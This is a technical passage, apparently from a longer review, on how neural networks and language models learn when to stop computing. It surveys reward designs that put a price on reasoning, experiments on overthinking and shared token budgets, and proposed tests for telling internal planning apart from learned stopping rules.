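PonderNet, which Andrea Banino, Jan Balaguer and Charles Blundell introduced in 2021, makes halting a matter of chance. After each step the network outputs a probability of stopping there, which determines the overall probability p_n that it stops at step n. The loss is

Σ_n p_n × loss_n + β × KL(p ‖ g)

where loss_n is the loss from answering at step n, and KL measures how far p departs from a reference distribution g. The reference is geometric, meaning that the chance of stopping is the same number λ at every step. Written out, the penalty is

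KL(p ‖ g) = E[N] × ln(1 / (1 − λ)) − H(p) + a constant

This is a penalty per step minus a bonus for varied stopping times, since H(p) is the entropy of the stopping time. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.01, each further step adds 0.0022 nats to the loss. PonderNet's loss therefore penalizes computation, and the designer sets the penalty indirectly by choosing how long the network should typically run.

Looped language models apply the idea at a larger scale. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, a family of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that trained on up to 7.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Ouro passes each token through the same stack of layers up to four times. After each loop, as *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) explains, an exit gate computes a halting probability from a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's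 current state. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) gives the objective for each token in the first stage of training as

Σ_d π(d) × loss_d − β × H(π)

Here π(d) is the probability of exiting after loop d, and loss_d is the prediction loss at that point. Without the entropy term, the gate learns to exit only after the last loop, where predictions are best. The entropy term prevents this by rewarding a spread of exits, which is equivalent to pulling π towards a uniform distribution.

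Pulling the exit distribution towards uniformity does not put a price on computation. The distribution that minimizes this objective makes π(d) proportional to exp(−loss_d / β). If all four loops predict a token equally well, each exit gets a probability of 25 per cent and the token takes 2.5 loops on average. With any positive price on computation, the best policy for that token would be to exit after the first loop.

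Ouro's second training stage comes closer to the theory. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes how it freezes the language model and trains only the gate, using the improvement from one more loop:

I_t = max(0, loss after loop t − 1 minus loss after loop t)

Training converts this improvement into a soft target between exiting and continuing. The improvement can be measured exactly during training because the true next token is known. In use, the gate's only input is the network's state, so it learns to estimate whether one more loop is worthwhile. The improvement at which the target favours neither exiting nor continuing acts as the price. This is a learned version of the myopic rule and has the same flaw. If two more loops help only when both are run, the first brings no improvement, and the gate learns to stop before it. *Enabling Dynamic Computation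 in Looped LMs* also disputes that Ouro's exits follow the difficulty of the token.

### Rewarding reasoning that improves a prediction

A looped model can decide only when to stop, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning also chooses what to compute. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, train that choice on ordinary text. Their method, Reinforcement Learning Pre-training, stops at some position in a document and has the model write a passage of reasoning c before it predicts the next token x. The reward for the passage is

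r(c) = ln p(x | text so far, c) − ln p̄(x | text so far)

where p is the model's probability after reasoning, and p̄ is the probability that a slowly updated average of its past versions assigns without reasoning. If the passage raises the probability of the token that actually comes next from 0.10 to 0.40, it earns ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A passage that lowers the probability from 0.40 to 0.10 loses the same amount.

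Of the training methods described here, this one most closely matches a bounded predictor. The model outputs a probability, and log loss scores that probability against the document's next token. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the expected reward for a passage of reasoning equals how much it reduces cross-entropy, the average log loss against the true distribution of next tokens. The reward therefore measures, after the reasoning, the benefit that Russell and Wefald's agent would have to estimate in advance. For a calibrated model, the measured and estimated benefits agree on average, and both equal the mutual information between the reasoning and the next token.

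A passage of reasoning can contain up to 2,048 tokens, and within that limit a long passage gets the same reward as a short one that leads to the same prediction. Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose the limit by experiment. Raising it from 64 to 2,048 tokens increased the model's average benchmark score from 11.50 to 42.17 per cent, while doubling it to 4,096 added only 0.04 points. They judged that this last increase wasn't worth the extra computation, and applied the same limit to every position in every document.

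A penalty of 0.001 nats per token would change what the model learns. Reasoning for 500 tokens would then have to make the next token 1.65 times as likely to offset the penalty, and many positions in ordinary text would not justify that much reasoning.

The training updates also never test whether the model should have reasoned at all. At each position, the method samples up to 16 passages in the main experiments and compares each one's reward with their average. Every passage must contain at least one token, and the no-reasoning term ln p̄ cancels out of the comparison because it is the same for every passage. The model therefore learns which reasoning predicts best, but it gets no direct training in the other half of metareasoning, knowing when to stop.

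A language model could average its predictions over several passages of reasoning, as the Predictor in Scientist AI does over its samples. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also prove that the averaged prediction scores at least as well as single passages do on average. Suppose two equally likely passages give the observed token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their average log score is −0.65, while the averaged probability of 0.6 scores −0.51. Scoring single passages in training therefore understates how much the reasoning helps a predictor that averages.

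On mathematics and science tests, the method raised the average score of a model with 1.7 billion parameters from 30.3 to 36.0 per cent. Further ordinary training on the same text gave 30.9. When total computation was equal, the method reached 43.4 per cent after training on 170 million tokens, while ordinary training reached 38.0 after 6 billion. These results are good evidence that the reward improves reasoning, but they are no evidence about whether the model reasons longer where reasoning helps more.

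*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes an earlier method whose reward is 1 if the model's prediction exactly matches the text that follows and 0 otherwise. Reasoning that increases the chance of a match from 0.01 to 0.10 raises the average reward by 0.09, and so does reasoning that increases it from 0.50 to 0.59. The log-likelihood reward gives 2.30 nats for the first change and 0.17 for the second. Like right-or-wrong grading, the match reward gives the model no reason to hedge.

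### Training with a Brier-score reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to reason, answer and then state its confidence q in the answer. Their method is called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR. If a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

a − (q − a)²

A model that is right with probability p and reports q = p earns p² on average, so its best choice is always the answer most likely to be right. Replacing the Brier term with log loss would remove this guarantee. An answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would then score 0, while an answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average.

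The reward also makes settling a question more valuable. If a model is 60 per cent sure of its answer, computing until it is certain raises its expected reward from 0.36 to 1, a gain of 0.64. Under right-or-wrong grading, the gain would be 0.40.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on factual questions that require combining several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. It answered 62.1 per cent correctly, compared with 63.0 per cent for a model trained with the ordinary correctness reward, but its average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03 rather than 0.37. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with the correctness reward and 0.40 for the model before either kind of training.

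Much of the uncertainty in the factual questions came from missing paragraphs, which more computation could not replace. In mathematics, which is a better test of computational uncertainty, the method reduced the gap from 0.26 to 0.10.

This method doesn't penalize long reasoning either. The network also reports its confidence only at the end, whereas deciding whether to keep thinking requires estimating what further thought will yield. The method does train the network to give the honest intermediate probabilities that a bounded predictor needs when it stops.

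### A network that learned when to plan

A time limit can discourage computation without an explicit penalty. Kristopher Jensen, Guillaume Hennequin and Marcelo Mattar showed this in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024). Their network searches for a hidden goal in a 16-square maze whose edges wrap around. Each time it finds the goal, it restarts from a random square and the goal stays in place. It has 20 seconds to reach the goal as many times as possible, and each move takes 0.4 seconds.

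Instead of moving, the network can perform a *rollout*, in which it samples a sequence of up to eight imagined moves from its own policy and predicts where they would lead. The result becomes an input that can change its next choice. A rollout brings no reward directly and takes 0.12 seconds, the time needed for 0.3 of a move, so it saves time overall only if it shortens the route by more than 0.3 moves on average.

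The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as possible in the time available. It learned to plan when planning was useful, without an outside controller to trigger planning. People who played the same game tended to pause longer in situations where the network performed more rollouts, although the training had not used human response times. Distance from the goal could explain part of this match, because people and the network both have more to plan when the goal is far away.

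The experiment satisfies all four premises in a small, well-defined task, so it is some of the clearest support for the argument. However, the network's rollouts improved its movements, and it was not scored on the accuracy of a reported probability. Applying the result to a bounded predictor assumes that training on prediction scores would teach the same thing as training to reach a goal.

### Charging language models for their reasoning

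De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, appear to have been the first to train a language model on a reward that they derived from the value of computation. For a question x with correct answer y, the reward for a chain of reasoning z is

R(z) = ln π(y | z, x) − ln π(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z)

where π is the model's own probability. The first two terms have the same form as the reward of Hatamizadeh and colleagues, and the third adds the missing price. De Sabbata and colleagues set γ to 0.1. For each question the model writes four chains of reasoning, and the method discards the ones that score below average and trains the model on the rest.

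With this penalty, a chain that is ten tokens longer than another scores equally well only if it makes the correct answer 2.7 times as likely. The no-reasoning term again cancels out, because the method compares only chains written for the same question. Otherwise, a 100-token chain would have to overcome a penalty of 10 nats, and it would beat an immediate answer only if it made the correct answer 22,000 times as likely. The penalty therefore teaches the model to prefer shorter chains, but the method doesn't test whether the question needed any reasoning.

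De Sabbata and colleagues compared their method with STaR, a similar procedure that keeps every chain leading to a correct answer, whatever its length. Across four sets of questions, their method used 23 per cent fewer tokens than STaR on a 3-billion-parameter model and 32 per cent fewer on an 8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy was slightly higher on both models, but the differences were within the margin of error.

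To test whether the models had learned to adapt their reasoning to the question or only to be brief, the researchers classed a question as easy if the original model could answer it without reasoning. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens.

| Model size | Training | Hard questions | Easy questions | Reduction on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | STaR | 195 | 128 | 34.4% |
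| 3 billion | With a price | 145 | 72 | 50.3% |
| 8 billion | STaR | 202 | 129.5 | 35.9% |
| 8 billion | With a price | 139 | 89 | 36.0% |

The price made the smaller model's reasoning more selective, but it shortened the larger model's reasoning by 31 per cent on both easy and hard questions. Even without a price, both models wrote about a third less on easy questions than on hard ones, so longer reasoning on harder questions isn't by itself evidence that a price has taught a model anything. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) says the method teaches models to adapt their reasoning to the problem, but notes that it optimizes abilities they already have and adds no new metacognitive component.

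Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, make the choice explicit. The first token of their model's response selects one of three modes: NoThink, Short or Long. During training, a correct answer after L further tokens earns

- 1.3 × 0.99984^L in NoThink mode, if it arrives within 1,024 tokens
- 1.2 × 0.99994^L in Short mode, if it arrives within 3,000 tokens
- 1.0 in Long mode, at any length up to the overall limit.

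If a model always picks the mode with the highest reward, a correct answer receives 1.30 when given instantly, 1.14 after 800 tokens and 1.00 after 3,000. The effective penalty is therefore about 0.02 per hundred tokens for the first 800 tokens, about 0.006 per hundred from there to 3,000, and zero after that.

The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, repeating the training three times. At first they forced it to try all three modes, and an added training term encouraged it to use them equally. On 500 problems not used in training, its mean response length fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while its accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.782. The model mostly chose NoThink for the problems that human graders had rated easiest and Long for the hardest.

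Kassenaar and colleagues also trained versions that always used one mode. Reaching the same accuracy with a fixed mode, or a mix of fixed modes, would take 27 per cent more tokens, so some of the saving must come from matching the mode to the problem, not just from general brevity. This matching carried over to new problems. Responses were 76 per cent shorter on grade-school word problems but only 12 per cent shorter on a much harder competition, where nearly every problem required long reasoning.

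The model chose its own mode after training with a price on computation, but the researchers removed that price for the final third of training. They gave correct answers the same reward in every mode and gradually removed the term that encouraged equal use of the modes. Nothing in the reward then favoured a short answer, and the limits on the brief modes made Long the safer choice. The three modes survived these 30 steps, although Long responses grew longer. The final model's choices therefore partly reflect the earlier price, and a much longer period without one might have eroded them. An earlier version with two modes had collapsed into a single mode on number puzzles, where extra reasoning rarely corrected a failed attempt.

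### Forecasts and outside controllers

A system can also learn to forecast what its computation will yield and leave the decision to a separate procedure. In *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called ZIP-RC. At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, including some it never uses. Manvi and colleagues trained these unused tokens' scores to represent a joint forecast of how good the finished answer will be and how many tokens remain. For training data, they sampled about 100,000 solutions to mathematics problems from each model and labelled each as correct or incorrect.

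The forecasts go to a search procedure that runs several attempts at a problem in parallel. At each step, it chooses which attempts to start, continue or abandon by maximizing

E[best final reward] − β × (α × E[total tokens] + (1 − α) × E[tokens in the longest attempt])

The weight β sets the price, and α divides it between total computation and waiting time. The expected best reward depends on the spread of the forecasts, as in Russell and Wefald's theory. Suppose each attempt is equally likely to end with a predicted quality of 1.0 or 0.2. A second attempt then raises the expected best quality from 0.6 to 0.8. If every attempt is certain to end at 0.6, a second one adds nothing.

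With a model of 1.7 billion parameters, the procedure solved 65.8 per cent of the problems from a difficult 2024 competition. A majority vote among three attempts solved 53.1 per cent with nearly the same amount of computation. On a mixture of easy and hard problems, the procedure scored 92.2 per cent and the majority vote scored 91.0 per cent.

The forecasts were informative but rough. At the start of an attempt, their average distance from the true distribution was 0.46, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Part of that distance comes from estimating the true distribution from only 256 attempts per problem. By the end of an attempt, the same model correctly classified 82 per cent of its wrong answers as wrong.

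ZIP-RC has no price in its training, and Manvi and colleagues deliberately keep the model's reasoning close to what it was before. The system therefore provides no direct evidence that a price teaches metareasoning. It shows that a language model can learn some of the quantities that metareasoning needs, including an estimate of where its unfinished reasoning will lead. Because the price is kept outside the model, an operator can also change β without retraining.

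Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, put the price in training but apply it to a second model. They treat overthinking as a failure of resource-rational metareasoning and train a controller with 4 billion parameters to correct it, leaving the reasoning model unchanged. The controller reads the reasoning at paragraph breaks and tells the other model to continue, be more concise, skip ahead or stop. Wrong answers incur a fixed penalty. Correct answers earn a fixed reward plus a bonus in proportion to

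(longest correct length − this length) / (longest correct length − shortest correct length)

where the lengths are those of the correct attempts at the same question. The price per token therefore varies. If the correct attempts range from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, using 100 more tokens loses a twentieth of the bonus, but if they range from 1,000 to 1,100, it loses all of it. The controller learns to prefer the shorter of its successful attempts, without learning a consistent exchange rate between tokens and accuracy.

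Across seven sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming, the controller shortened the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model by 53.3 per cent and raised its accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. Without further training, it also shortened the reasoning of a different, 14-billion-parameter model by 50.3 per cent and raised its accuracy by 2.9 points. The controller reads only the text the models write, so that text must contain clues about when to stop, and many of those clues must be common to different models. The reasoning models learned nothing about the price on computation, so if any part of the system has learned metareasoning, it is the controller, which makes no predictions of its own about the problem.

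## The view that networks learn cheap stopping rules instead

A penalty on computation rewards a network for stopping at the right time, regardless of the mechanism that makes it stop. On the opposing view, training will therefore find the least computationally demanding rule that stops the network at about the right time, such as a threshold on confidence or a cue that marks some questions as hard. A network with such a rule never estimates how much its next step would improve its prediction.

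### Rules that training can settle in advance

A bounded-optimal program need not reason about its own computation, because that reasoning takes running time. Russell and Subramanian consider it "seldom useful" to find the best computations from scratch for every decision.

The primality example shows how little a predictor may gain from metareasoning. When a predictor can only use trial division, and each division reduces its score by 0.03 nats, its best policy is to divide by 7, 11 and 13 and then stop, for a net value of 0.029 nats. If it finds this policy by estimating the value of each division beforehand, and each estimate takes a quarter as much computation as a division, it makes 3.4 estimates on average. These reduce its score by 0.025 nats, leaving a net value of 0.004. A predictor that always tries 7, 11 and 13 without estimating, stopping early only if it finds a factor, keeps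 the full 0.029 nats.

In other problems, the best policy is to stop once confidence reaches a threshold. Hay and colleagues give the example of an action whose success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3. When each simulation lowers utility by 0.006, the best policy is to stop when successes and failures differ by two. At that point the agent is 80 per cent sure of one of the two rates, so a network that stops at 80 per cent confidence follows the optimal policy without calculating the value of computation.

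The rule is optimal only when each simulation reduces utility by that amount. If the reduction were 0.003 instead, the best policy would be to wait for a difference of three, which corresponds to 89 per cent confidence. A network that still stopped at 80 per cent confidence would get about 90 per cent of the available net benefit, so an outdated rule can still perform well.

A confidence threshold works badly when more computation won't make the network more confident. Confidence about the 10^100th digit of π stays at 10 per cent however long the predictor runs, so the rule would use up the whole budget without improving the prediction. A network that handles both questions like this and questions where computation helps also needs a cue to tell them apart. More kinds of question require more cues and thresholds, and at some point a general estimate of the value of computation might take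 less capacity than a long list of special rules. The dispute about large networks depends partly on whether their training is varied enough to reach that point.

Designers can also make these choices outside the network. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that divides a token budget among a batch of questions and gives nothing to those where the expected benefit doesn't justify the tokens. *Token-Budgeted Escalation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) tests a similar idea for choosing which questions get a deeper document search. With a tight budget, ranking questions by predicted gain per token gave an average quality of 0.524, compared with 0.490 for ranking by predicted gain alone. At equal token use the advantage was 0.032, with a 95 per cent interval that just included zero. The paper's subtitle describes benefit as the bottleneck and cost as predictable.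 This fits the opposing view, because a metareasoner has to estimate benefit, while a stopping rule that needs little computation avoids that step.

### Networks with a fixed number of layers

A fixed-depth network cannot adjust how long it computes on a query, and neither can the Predictor in Scientist AI when it returns the result of a single pass. Instead, gradient descent determines, across the whole distribution of training queries, which problems get the network's limited capacity and which get hedged answers.

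Suppose a network has room for only three trial divisions. Training that reaches the lowest loss will teach it to divide by 7, 11 and 13, which reduces the loss by 0.108 nats, compared with 0.076 for 11, 13 and 17. The myopic rule also selects 7, 11 and 13, but the network never compares the divisions when it answers.

Training also weighs queries by how often they occur. Suppose a spare block of layers could serve either of two kinds of query. It would reduce the loss by 0.5 nats on one kind, which makes up 10 per cent of the training data, or by 0.69 nats on the other, which makes up 1 per cent. Averaged over all queries, the gains are 0.05 and 0.007 nats, so training gives the block to the common kind and leaves predictions on the rare kind hedged. A predictor that could choose at run time would have more reason to compute on a rare query than on a common one, because the gain per query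 is larger.

Statistical work on inference calls part of this loss the "amortisation gap". *Hybrid predictive coding* describes it as the accuracy that a network loses because it uses one set of parameters for the whole dataset instead of parameters fitted to each case.

*A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) uses the same idea to explain why people give too little weight to prior probabilities in some experiments and too little weight to new evidence in others. It proposes that people rely on amortized inference with limited capacity, which becomes most accurate on the queries they meet most often.

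An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce both errors. Suppose a network can use either the prior or the evidence but lacks the capacity to combine them. In its training queries, the prior odds are always 9 to 1 for one side or the other, and the evidence favours a side by only 3 to 2. The network does best by reporting the prior, which gives one side a probability of 90 per cent. Using the evidence as well would reduce its log loss by only 0.007 nats. A second network trains on queries with weak priors and strong evidence, and learns to report the evidence alone.

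Both networks are calibrated on their own training queries. Suppose each is then given a query with prior odds of 9 to 1 in favour and evidence of 9 to 1 against. The exact answer is 50 per cent, but the first network outputs 90 per cent because it does not use the evidence, and the second outputs 10 per cent because it does not use the prior. Training fixed these omissions before the query arrived, so neither results from a choice about this particular query.

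In a new experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues controlled which of the two errors people made by changing the mix of queries they answered. This is evidence that experience with a set of queries shapes people's later errors, as training does in a limited network. The theory also accounts for some effects of memory and for variation in people's answers. These results don't establish that people answer in a single pass, and Dasgupta and colleagues discuss combining their account with the sampling models of Vul and others.

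A network can still vary which computations it performs within a single pass. Attention, which combines information from different parts of a text in a language model, weights words differently depending on the query. Some networks also contain a router, a small component that scores several blocks and sends each token through the few with the highest scores. A router could in principle learn to score blocks by how much they would improve the final answer, which would be a limited form of metareasoning. It could also learn a simple association, such as sending digits to one block and place names to another. Either way, the total amount of computation stays the same.

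### Overthinking

Models that write out their reasoning can determine when to stop, and they sometimes continue after further reasoning no longer helps. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with reasoning budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model stopped early, they inserted "Wait" to make it continue.

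DeepSeek-R1-32B, the better model, increased in accuracy from 28.2 per cent at 500 tokens to 55.8 per cent at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9 per cent at 16,000. The other model, s1-32B, peaked at 47.6 per cent and fell to 45.8. On another set of problems, which were rated by difficulty, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest and 7,500 for the hardest, so any single limit would be wrong for many problems.

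In the theory of Russell and Wefald, computation that uses no time or other resources cannot make a rational agent's expected result worse, because the agent correctly weighs whatever it finds. These models did not weigh their findings correctly. The researchers read 80 cases in which longer reasoning had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and in 54 of them the model had explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In one case, the model correctly counted 220 arrangements within 4,000 tokens, then decided that it might have overcounted and changed its answer to 198.

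The late decline of 0.9 percentage points is small, about half a problem out of 60. The paper also reports that harmful changes of answer outnumber helpful ones from about 7,000 tokens onwards. However, those counts deserve little weight, because the paper describes them as totals from each budget to the end, and the totals for harmful changes grow as the range gets shorter, which is impossible.

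Inserting "Wait" also overrode the models' own decisions to stop, so most of the experiment measures the effect of forcing them to continue. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked at 312 cases in which DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote more than 8,000 tokens unprompted. Accuracy was 52.1 per cent for responses of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 47.3 per cent for those above 12,000. But harder problems lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so accuracy would probably fall with length even if the model always stopped at the best moment.

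Simple signs predicted the harm, which is a more useful result for the opposing view. The researchers tracked words of hesitation, changes in the model's intermediate answer and drops in its confidence. Together, at a setting that caught 80 per cent of the harmful changes, these signs were right 76.3 per cent of the time. A network could learn to stop when such signs appear, without forecasting where its reasoning would lead.

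### Dividing one budget among several questions

A token budget shared across questions is a harder test, because the value of continuing on one question has to be weighed against what the same tokens could gain on another. Suppose a model has 2,000 tokens for two questions, and each takes 1,500 tokens to solve. If the first is worth 3 points and the second 10, a model that works in order scores 3. To score 10, it has to select the second question as the better use of its tokens, and it can't do that based on confidence in its current answer.

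In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on seven reasoning models: two smaller DeepSeek-R1 models, three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. They made 150 exams from a collection of mathematics problems, 50 each with 5, 10 and 20 questions. Each model saw the whole exam, the points for each question and the total token budget, and could answer in any order or skip questions. The models gave their final answers in a separate turn that didn't count against the budget.

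The researchers roughly divided each model's reasoning by question, using labels such as "Q3" in the text. They measured how the tokens spent on each question, and the order in which the model worked on the questions, correlated with each question's position in the exam, difficulty and points. The results for position and difficulty each control for the other. A correlation of 1 means two rankings match exactly, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they don't match in either direction.

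| Correlation | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Solving order and position | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Effort and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Solving order and point value | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

Across all lengths, a question's position in the exam correlated with effort at −0.34 and with solving order at 0.68. The models mostly worked through the exam in order and spent less on later questions, almost regardless of points. Harder questions got more tokens, but this effect faded as the exams got longer and the choice of where to spend tokens mattered more. Fan and colleagues interpret this effect as models reacting to difficulty once they have started a question. A rule that continues until the answer looks settled would produce the same pattern.

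On exams with 20 questions, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40 per cent of them on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on 23 per cent. To see whether these were the right questions, the researchers gave each model every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, and calculated points per token for those it solved. In exams of 10 questions with random point values and the easiest questions first, the questions that models worked on overlapped by 59 per cent with the best choices, the same as chance, and by 76 per cent with the earliest questions. The models also used 32 per cent of their tokens on questions they had got wrong even with the large separate budget. A confidence threshold would cause this, because a model would keep working on a question for as long as its answer seemed unsettled.

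A prompt that told the models to plan how to use their tokens raised the share of questions the smaller models worked on, from 40 to 54 per cent in the longest exams. The correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08, so the models spread their tokens more evenly without directing them to better questions. In short exams, four of the seven models scored higher with a shared token budget than when they answered each question separately with an equal share of the tokens. None did with 20 questions, where the shared budget lowered scores by 5.0 percentage points on average, although part of that loss could come from the confusion of having many questions in one prompt.

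Qwen3-32B did respond to the number of points each question earned, although its scores gained little from it. When the hardest questions came first, the correlation between its solving order and the order of the exam was 0.55 if hard questions earned more points, 0.26 if all earned the same, and −0.25 if hard questions earned fewer. The questions and their order were the same each time. The two DeepSeek-V4 models mostly kept to the given order when hard questions with few points came first, and scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the easy questions came first. Four models also took a test on short computer programs and solved the questions almost exactly in the order given, with a correlation of 0.99.

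Models also did poorly when they had to plan the whole budget in advance. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) gave 20 models pools of about 30 problems and asked each for an ordered plan with a token allowance for every problem. The total budget was half the tokens the same model had used to attempt them all. On a scale where 0 matches a random order and 1 matches a planner who knows every problem's token use and result, the plans averaged 0.10 when only the total was enforced and −0.60 when each allowance was enforced too.

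The second score overstates the failure because the models' plans had binding token allowances and the random order used for comparison did not. A plan that set aside 900 tokens for a 1,000-token solution used all 900 and got no credit. A fairer comparison keeps each model's choice and order of problems but divides the budget equally among them. The equal division recovered 57 per cent of the difference between the two scores, so dividing the budget by the models' own estimates worked worse than an even split. This was still true in pools made up only of problems the model had already solved.

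### Training under a shared budget

Defenders of the argument from training can reply that these tests measure transfer. Neither study shows that the models had trained on shared budgets with stated point values, so the results do not show what penalizing computation during training would produce. This is a good reply, but if training on single questions had taught the models to estimate the value of their own computation in general, they should have done better when they had to divide it among several questions. The results are therefore moderate evidence that these models lack a general skill of metareasoning, but weak evidence about what training could teach.

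Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on exams of three mathematics problems (one easy, one medium and one from a difficult competition), with a shared budget of 1,024 tokens per exam. The model had to answer in the order given but could skip a problem.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to label each problem before answering it. The four labels were "under 256 tokens needed", "256 to 512", "over 512" and "skip". They came from the model's own earlier attempts, and problems it kept failing were labelled "skip". The second stage used reinforcement learning, with one point for each answer that was correct and had the right label. The table gives the average score out of 3 when the harder problems came first, and the share of the score lost compared with putting the easier ones first.

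| Training | Score with 1,024 tokens | Lost to order | Score with 512 tokens | Lost to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 32% | 0.15 | 73% |
| Reinforcement for correct answers only | 1.15 | 4% | 0.51 | 50% |
| Labels only | 0.95 | 4% | 0.81 | 10% |
| Labels, then reinforcement | 1.12 | 2% | 0.93 | 14% |

The second row is the closest to the argument from training, because the model earned points only for correct answers under a fixed total budget and was not taught to judge how much of it each problem would use. Its score more than doubled at the budget it had trained with, and the order of the problems almost stopped affecting it. Poor allocation is therefore not inevitable in language models. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) similarly trains a model that searches for information, rewarding correct answers in proportion to the unused budget.

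But when the budget was halved, the model without labels lost half its score because of the order of the problems, as one would expect if it had learned habits of token use that suited a budget of 1,024. The fully trained model adapted much better. At 512 tokens it scored 0.93, against 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a model over 400 times its size. It also did better than the untrained model on papers with four or five problems. With 4,096 tokens it scored hardly more than with 1,024, either because the remaining problems were too hard for it or because it kept to the lengths it had learned.

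Supporters of the opposing view can accept all of this. The model learned to label problems by difficulty from advance measurements of the computation they required, and its labels matched the actual amount 87 to 92 per cent of the time. A model that skips problems it labels hopeless can save much computation without comparing what its next steps would yield on different problems.

Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the model could respond to each problem's point value. Every correct answer counted equally in training. They later rescored the model's answers, giving 3 points for the hardest problems, 2 for the medium ones and 1 for the easiest, but the model had written those answers without seeing the values. It is still unknown whether training under a shared budget would teach a model to follow stated point values.

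## How to tell planning about computation from a learned stopping rule

Both views allow that a network can learn to stop computing at sensible moments. They part over what inside the network makes it stop. At least three mechanisms could produce equally good timing:

- *A threshold on present uncertainty.* The network stops once it is confident enough, and represents nothing about further computation.
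- *A learned estimate.* During training, the network has come to associate states like its present one with how much continuing usually gained. It stops when that amount falls below the price.
- *Internal planning.* While working on the query, the network represents what particular later computations would yield, and it chooses its present step because of them.

The predictor has divided a number near one million by 7, 11 and 13, found no factor, and now gives it a 38 per cent chance of being prime. If it stops only at 80 per cent confidence, it keeps dividing, because it is only 62 per cent sure that the number is composite. If it uses a learned estimate, it may stop because divisions at this stage have usually gained less than their penalty, or begin Fermat's test because doing so has usually brought a net gain. If it plans, it does the first of the test's 19 squarings because it represents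 that all 19 together would settle the question and gain more than their penalty.

On familiar numbers, a learned estimate and internal planning lead to the same behaviour. Suppose we add to the query that only ten more steps are available. The test needs more than ten squarings, so a planner would not begin it. A network with a learned estimate would probably begin it anyway, unless its training had included such limits.

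### Four tests

The simplest test is to change the penalty for computation, or the stakes, while the network is in use. Multiplying the score by eight has the same effect on the best stopping point as dividing the penalty by eight. A fixed threshold stays the same after either change. In the example with success rates of 1/3 and 2/3, a network that still stopped at 80 per cent confidence after the penalty was halved would fail the test. The test is fair only if the network receives the penalty as an input and was trained with varying penalties. Training with a single penalty can fix that value in the weights, and then even a network that plans would not respond to a new one.

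The exclusive-or question, in which two hidden bits are informative only together, tests whether a network plans more than one step ahead. A network with a myopic estimate of the value of computation stops without computing either bit. But computing the first bit doesn't prove planning. A network with a confidence threshold also computes it, because its confidence is still below the threshold, and a network trained on many such pairs may have learned to start them out of habit. A better test leaves enough budget for only one bit. A planner would then answer "one half" immediately, while a network with a threshold would compute a bit that is useless by itself.

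Another test uses queries that are equally uncertain but only some of which can be resolved. Suppose two coded messages are equally likely to mean yes or no, and only one comes with its key. A threshold rule treats them alike and uses up its budget on the message it cannot decode. A learned estimate distinguishes them if training included messages with and without keys. To test for more than a response to familiar cues, a query could include a key and, elsewhere, a note that the key belongs to a different message.

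A learned estimate that generalizes widely could pass all of these tests, so behavioural tests can rule out a mechanism more easily than establish planning. The remaining test edits the network's activations. If a planner is about to compute the first of two bits, changing its representation of the second from readable to unreadable should stop it from doing so. A network with a learned estimate should respond if the estimated gain is edited, but it has no separate representation of the later result to edit.

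| Test | Threshold on present uncertainty | Learned estimate | Internal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a new price or new stakes | Stops at the same point | Adjusts within the range seen in training | Adjusts to unfamiliar values too |
| Offer a useful pair but allow only one step | Takes the useless step | Declines it if training included such limits | Declines it |
| Mix resolvable and unresolvable queries | Spends the same effort on both | Separates familiar kinds | Separates unfamiliar kinds too |
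| Edit an internal signal | Responds to changes in confidence | Responds to changes in the estimated gain | Responds to changes in the represented result of a later step |

### Planning moves in Sokoban

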